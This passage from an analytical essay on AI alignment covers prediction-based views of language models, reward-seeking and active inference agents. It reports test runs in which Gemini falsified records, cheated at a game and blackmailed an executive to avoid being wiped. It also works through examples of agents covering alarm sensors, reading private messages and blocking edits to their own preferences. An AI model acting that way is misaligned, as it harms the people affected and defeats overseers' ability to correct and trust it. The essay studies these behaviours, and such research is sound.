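The more worrying prediction is that models would learn to change the world to match their forecasts, without anyone intending it. For example, suppose a chatbot can end a message with "Shall I go on?" or "What do you think?", and that both are equally common in its training text. The answer to "Shall I go on?" is usually yes or no, with a surprise of about 0.7 nats, while the answer to "What do you think?" might have a surprise of 30 nats.

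A model trained only on recordings asks each question half the time. If developers instead let the model choose the question and reinforced choices that led to less surprising replies, it would learn to ask only "Shall I go on?". This is the dark room problem again, except that the agent also narrows the conversation for its users. A more capable system might make people's opinions more alike so that it could predict them more easily.

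Retraining on text that earlier models influenced doesn't by itself create this incentive. Training fits each new model to the text available, without comparing that text to what different outputs would have produced. The repeated correction described in an earlier section works the same way.

The world can still become more predictable as a side effect. Suppose people write "start" 60% of the time and "begin" 40%, and half of next year's text comes from a chatbot that always picks the likelier word. The share of "start" rises to 80%, and the average surprise of the choice falls from 0.67 to 0.50 nats. If the chatbot instead picked each word with the probability it predicted, the share would stay at 60%. The rise comes from the setting that controls how the chatbot chooses words, so lower surprise isn't evidence that a model is trying to make its predictions come true.

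### What counts as acting to be right?

Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between a training objective that rewards prediction, a trained model that predicts, and a system that acts to make its predictions come true. The first two certainly apply to language models, since pretraining rewards prediction and developers can measure how much probability pretrained models assign to text they haven't seen.

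After reinforcement learning, it is less clear what a model's probabilities are forecasts of. Training no longer fits them to text that somebody else wrote. They do match the model's own next token, but only because the system draws the token from them, just as a loaded die's odds match its rolls.

To show that a system acts to make its predictions come true, an experimenter would have to find that it chooses outputs because of their effect on its later prediction errors. In the chatbot example, the model would produce "Shall I go on?" more often than the question appears in its training text, and would lose that preference if both questions got equally predictable replies. The experiments below test only whether a model's expectations affect what it does, which could also be true of a simulator that doesn't choose outputs to reduce its prediction errors.

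### "Prediction all the way down"

In the 2026 post on self-prediction, Richard Ngo's mentee argues that language models have no utility or reward function, only "prediction all the way down". On this view, a model works out which world best fits what it has read, and its output continues that world.

The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied Gemini 3.1 Pro in three sets of tests:

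- 400 runs on office tasks where the model can meet its target only by doing something unethical, such as inventing missing patient records before an audit;
- 60 runs of a game in which the model has 15 queries to find a number between 1 and 1,024, but the hints "higher" and "lower" are wrong 30% of the time, so an honest player will usually fail, while a cheat can open the file that contains the answer;
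- 100 runs of a story in which an executive is about to wipe the AI, which has found out about his affair and could blackmail him.

Another model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had noticed that the situation was artificial. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the runs where it clearly had noticed as it did overall, although researchers often assume that a model which notices this will behave better.

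Gemini avoided unethical actions when it identified a possible trap, took fewer when it classified the task as an ethics test, and took more when it classified the task as a puzzle or a role in a simulation. In one run, it called the task a classic AI ethics test but still falsified the data, writing "Oh my god, this is an incredibly clever puzzle!"

The post argues that a predictor would behave like this, because blackmail usually comes next in such a story, but an agent with a stable preference about blackmail, or about looking good to its examiners, would not. In one run, Gemini judged its draft blackmail email by how well it fitted the scenario, then sent it.

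The DeepMind team found only an association between Gemini's reading of the situation and its behaviour, and says it has no direct evidence that the first caused the second. Gemini mostly suspected ethics tests or puzzles, so the findings about traps and simulations rest on fewer runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same tests, although they also began as text predictors. Their difference from Gemini must come from other parts of their training or from what they have learned to expect of an AI in such a story.

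### Did reinforcement learning teach the model to seek reward?

A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning has given models something like the goal of doing whatever gets a good grade. Developers reward models for solving hard problems by any method that passes, so a model that mistakes an ethics test for a puzzle may do what earned reward in other puzzles. This would also explain why Gemini often cheated at the number game despite instructions not to, and why it still often cheated when the instructions also allowed it to give up.

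In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents describe graders who reward a certain style of code and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. The gap is negative if the model tends to follow the leaders' preferences instead. The opposed preferences matter because a model trained on documents about only the graders might adopt the style just from having seen it mentioned.

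They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew during training. When the documents set users, company leaders or regulators against one another instead, the gaps stayed small. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise not to use a tool and then can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

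The team checked the method on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. That model's average grader gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is stronger evidence than the Gemini data, because Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs and observed what followed. It isn't evidence about Gemini itself, and o3's later safety training may have changed the result. But the simulator view alone doesn't explain why o3 would come to care more and more about graders in particular.

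A defender of prediction could answer that reinforcement learning has only changed which continuations the model gives high probability. That is true of any training, so it would hold whatever o3 did. The post makes the more specific claim that a model has no goal that stays the same across situations. The growing tendency of o3 to side with the grader, on both coding style and honesty, is evidence against this claim.

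### Do expectations about AI become behaviour?

If language models act as they predict an AI would, stories about dangerous AI could help produce it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

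The team then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the team wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
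|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad behaviour do harm is much weaker. Stories of bad behaviour made no difference on questions without matching documents. On the others, they raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, and choosing at random would give 50%. Removing text about AI improved behaviour by more than this, but it took out neutral discussion as well as frightening stories. The team could also afford only one training run for each model.

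All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad stories was also better aligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

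OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

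On the dilemmas from the earlier study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The two models that had read about AIs scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. On the other two, the model that had read good stories did better on blackmail, and the one that had read bad stories did better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven, so being reminded of the subject may have mattered more than whether the stories were good or bad. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

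In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in tests and concluded that reward was not the main cause. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model met an unfamiliar situation with tools and emails, it fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a drama. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

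Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement from such documents reportedly lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing the particular character it was meant to be, then on example conversations. OpenAI used stories about AIs in general, then trained on problems with right answers. Either difference could explain why only Anthropic's documents changed how a model acted as an agent, but neither team tested the two differences separately.

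## Would agents built this way be easier to align?

Developers shape a language model's behaviour indirectly, with text and rewards, and then have to test what it has learned. Some supporters of active inference want to build agents whose beliefs and preferences are written down separately, so that people can read and change them. They also expect these agents to be cautious, because the agents track their own uncertainty, and hard to corrupt, because they have no external reward to exploit.

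### What the proponents propose

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, argue that explicit generative models would let people query an agent's beliefs and trace how it reached a conclusion. They add that agents that shared parts of their models could take each other's perspective and that of their users. The white paper reports no new experiments, and all its authors list an affiliation with VERSES, the company behind AXIOM. It rates the theory of agents that understand their users as "established", but software demonstrations only as "provisional". It warns that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology.

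Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, sketch a robot that infers a person's generative model and tries to protect that person from harm. They define well-being as the log-probability that the person's model assigns to their experiences, so harm is the same as surprise. The robot prefers low harm and chooses its plans by expected free energy. They expect the robot to learn obedience too, because people are surprised when a robot disobeys them. The proposal is purely conceptual, and it needs agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, which nobody had built. The paper declares no competing interests, though Da Costa and Friston both list VERSES as an affiliation.

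Defining harm as surprise can make relieving pain count as harmful. If a patient expects pain on 90% of days, a painful day has a surprise of 0.1 nats and a painless day 2.3, so the robot would do better by this measure to leave the pain untreated. Supporters can reply that the patient's model also contains a preference for health, which makes pain surprising however common it is. But the robot then has to work out which of the patient's expectations are forecasts and which are preferences, and the dark room problem showed how hard that is.

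*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) argues that engineers can't keep writing reward functions for every new task. It gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory robot that notices that a solution has turned acidic. The robot picks the lowest-scoring of three plans: measuring the acidity and then correcting it carefully (0.2), asking a human (0.4), or adding a base at once (0.6). With the example's numbers, the formula in the paper's pseudocode gives the chosen plan a score of −1.85, not 0.2, but the order of the plans stays the same.

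A companion paper, *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025), proposes that a language model write the agent's beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences. Agents at higher levels would pass preferences down to those below, with human values at the top. Wen hasn't tested this design either.

### Can people read what the agent believes?

People can inspect and change the preferences of a small agent. Anyone who looks at the key-fetching robot's tables can see that its preferences give finding keys a probability of 0.95, and can change that number. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, claims that beliefs and preferences in such models drive action "in a fully explainable way". AXIOM offers some practical support, since its developers could find the variable for colour and make the agent ignore it.

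Larger agents lose much of this advantage. The agent that Nuijten and de Vries built has an explicit preference, but its beliefs about how the world works are stored in a neural network whose features have no labels. Reading the goal alone isn't enough for safety. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives the example of a drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza but whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. Even a table can be hard to read if it has a hundred thousand entries. Wen says that in complex environments, numerical preferences are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network.

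Wen's sentences would be easy to read, but a neural network would write and interpret them, and its behaviour might not follow from them. Wen raises this objection to a rival method, warning that models may learn to give "safe-sounding" answers unconnected to what they do. Developers already rely on reading the text language models write while reasoning, but Levine notes that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

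An experiment could test whether the laboratory robot's sentences control its actions. Suppose the robot has written "the solution is acidic" and is about to add a base. If an experimenter changes the sentence to "the solution is neutral" and the robot still adds the base, the sentence didn't control that action.

### A dry bench and a silent alarm

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Wen objects to reward functions because engineers have to anticipate every failure and add a penalty for it. But somebody also has to anticipate the weighted preferences that Wen's robot has about spills, damage to enzymes, time, waste and record-keeping.

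A preference can therefore be wrong in the same ways as a reward. Wen's robot prefers that no corrosive liquid touches the bench, and it has a detector that sounds an alarm when liquid does. Suppose a designer writes this preference as a probability of 0.99 for a silent detector and 0.01 for an alarm. The robot can pour slowly, which causes a spill 5% of the time, or cover the detector with a plastic sheet and pour fast, which causes a spill 30% of the time but never an alarm. The table gives the expected free energy of each option, and also shows what happens if the designer writes the preference about the bench itself:

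| Option | Chance of a spill | Chance of an alarm | Score if it prefers a silent detector | Score if it prefers a dry bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour slowly | 5% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cover the detector and pour fast | 30% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The robot that prefers a silent detector covers the detector and spills acid six times as often. A reward-maximising agent would do the same if its rewards were the logarithms of the same preferences.

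*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls this kind of tampering "wireheading", in which an agent interferes with the measurement instead of doing the task. The paper argues that the solution is to design systems in which agents can't control their reward signals. An active inference agent has no separate reward signal, but if its preferences are about observations, it could satisfy them by tampering with its sensors, so the sensors need the same protection.

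A robot that prefers a dry bench has no incentive to cover the detector, provided its model includes the fact that a covered detector stays silent when the bench is wet. A robot that learned its model in a laboratory where nobody ever covered the detector might not know this. The new preference is also incomplete, since a robot could satisfy it by pouring acid on the floor instead of the bench. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the general problem to one in economics, where an employer who can't fully observe a worker pays for something measurable and gets more of that instead of what the employer wanted.

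### Does uncertainty make the agent cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues expect both parts of expected free energy to make an agent cautious. Minimizing risk should keep the agent away from very unwanted outcomes, and minimizing ambiguity should make it find out more before it acts, like an assistant that asks clarifying questions about a request.

A very low reward for unwanted outcomes would also keep an agent away from them. The risk term can even make an agent less cautious, because it favours varied outcomes, and an agent that doesn't know where a plan leads predicts very varied ones.

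Torresan and colleagues found this in a grid of nine squares. Their agents had to get from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves, and didn't know at first what their actions did. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans worked. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, because they had rarely tried those failing plans and couldn't predict the results.

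Suppose that the preference prior gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar four-step route passes through three other squares, which add 4.6 nats of risk each, and ends at the goal, which adds 0.1, for a total of 13.9. A plan that the agent thinks is equally likely to put it in any of the nine squares at each step adds only 1.9 nats per step, for a total of 7.6, so it scores better than the route that works. If one of the squares were a stairwell with a preferred probability of one in a million, the unknown plan would still score better, at 11.7, despite a one in nine chance of being in the stairwell at each step. The ambiguity term doesn't change the ranking, because the agent can always see which square it is in.

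In the experiment, another term penalised plans whose results the agent couldn't predict, but the penalty wasn't always large enough. Softer preferences reduced the problem. Agents with a precise goal for every step avoided it, and all ten of them reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents also learn where unfamiliar plans lead by trying them, which is harmless in an empty grid but can be dangerous near a stairwell. Experimenters could easily test the claim about caution further by offering agents an unfamiliar and dangerous option, and comparing active inference with a reward-maximiser that has the same preferences and a penalty for uncertainty.

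Curiosity can do harm even when the agent isn't in danger. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user wants to let a visitor in, and considers yes and no equally likely. The user sometimes misunderstands the question, so asking gives the right answer 90% of the time and is worth 0.37 nats. Reading the user's private messages would reveal the answer with certainty and is worth 0.69 nats. The assistant will therefore read the messages unless its preferences make that at least 0.32 nats worse than asking, and the designer has to anticipate this. Da Costa and colleagues describe their agents as naturally curious about others and acknowledge that an agent could use what it learns to manipulate or deceive people.

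### Will the agent accept correction?

If evidence does little to change an agent's goal, people may also find the goal hard to correct. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that agents could instead learn their preferences from data. People could then correct a preference by giving the agent evidence, but other evidence could also change it.

Suppose the laboratory robot learns its preference for a dry bench by counting the wet and dry benches it sees, starting with 99 imaginary dry benches and 1 imaginary wet one. After it has seen 100 real wet benches, its preference for a dry one falls from 0.99 to 0.50, so repeated accidents have made it more accepting of a wet bench. If it starts with a million imaginary benches in the same proportion, the same 100 accidents hardly change its preference. But its preference also hardly changes if the laboratory installs a waterproof bench and staff show the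 robot 100 examples of harmless spills.

The staff could avoid this by editing the preference directly, which is an advantage of having it written down. But a robot that can foresee the edit will judge it by its present preference. If the robot expects to keep the bench dry 99% of the time now and 50% of the time after the edit, allowing the edit adds 1.6 nats of risk for every later observation. The robot's better plan is then to prevent the edit if it can. Agents that maximise reward have the same problem, so it is not specific to active inference. But it does count against Wen's claim that the drive to minimise surprise makes agents responsive to correction.

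Wen expects agents of this design to develop forms of self-preservation, and recommends watching for "survival strategies" among obsolete agents about to be replaced. Wen's proposed safeguard is to require agents to state such goals in plain language, which works only if they state them truthfully. Wen also proposes measuring how well agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift and how readable their reasoning is. These experiments could settle much of the dispute about correction, but the paper reports no results.

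Da Costa and colleagues accept that their robot would sometimes disobey an explicit order, because it would do what it judged best for a person. They conclude that such robots should have limited powers until the robots understand what is good for people better than people do. It is unclear who would decide that a robot had reached that point, since its judgement would by then be better than that of the people checking it. The robot in Wen's laboratory example also prefers acting on its own to asking a human, though its only task is to correct the acidity of a solution.

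### Shared models and conflicting interests

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that people should worry less about an AI's goals and more about its generative model. He reasons that if people and AIs had the same facts, science, ethics and ways of reasoning, they should arrive at the same plans, and their goals would align as a result. A reader replied that two identical agents in a place with only enough resources for one would agree about everything and still have to compete. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat.

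Friston and colleagues also expect shared goals to emerge from shared models, but they warn against relationships like that between predator and prey, in which a predator can model its prey very well without sharing its goals.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested whether understanding a partner leads to cooperation. Albarracin also co-wrote the VERSES white paper. Simulated agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other). Each agent predicted its partner's next move, and weighted its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

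We can work out what an agent that looks only one round ahead should do. If it expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating instead of defecting loses it 1 + q and gains its partner 4 − q. It should therefore cooperate when

λ > (1 + q) / 5.

The agent always defects when λ is zero, no matter how well it predicts. When λ is above 0.4, it cooperates even with a partner that is certain to defect, so it gets 0 and the partner gets 5.

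The simulations had similar results. Agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' payoffs mostly defected. When both agents gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, they kept cooperating, but when only one did, the other exploited it. Agents that looked further ahead cooperated much more with a partner that answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The agents chose their actions using a table of payoffs, not a preference prior, so the experiment tests the effect of caring about others and is only weak evidence about active inference in particular.

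An agent that serves several people also has to weigh their interests against each other. For illustration, Da Costa and colleagues use a preference prior that treats everyone's well-being equally and independently. They call the choice of this prior a complex ethical and societal question, and running simulations cannot settle it.
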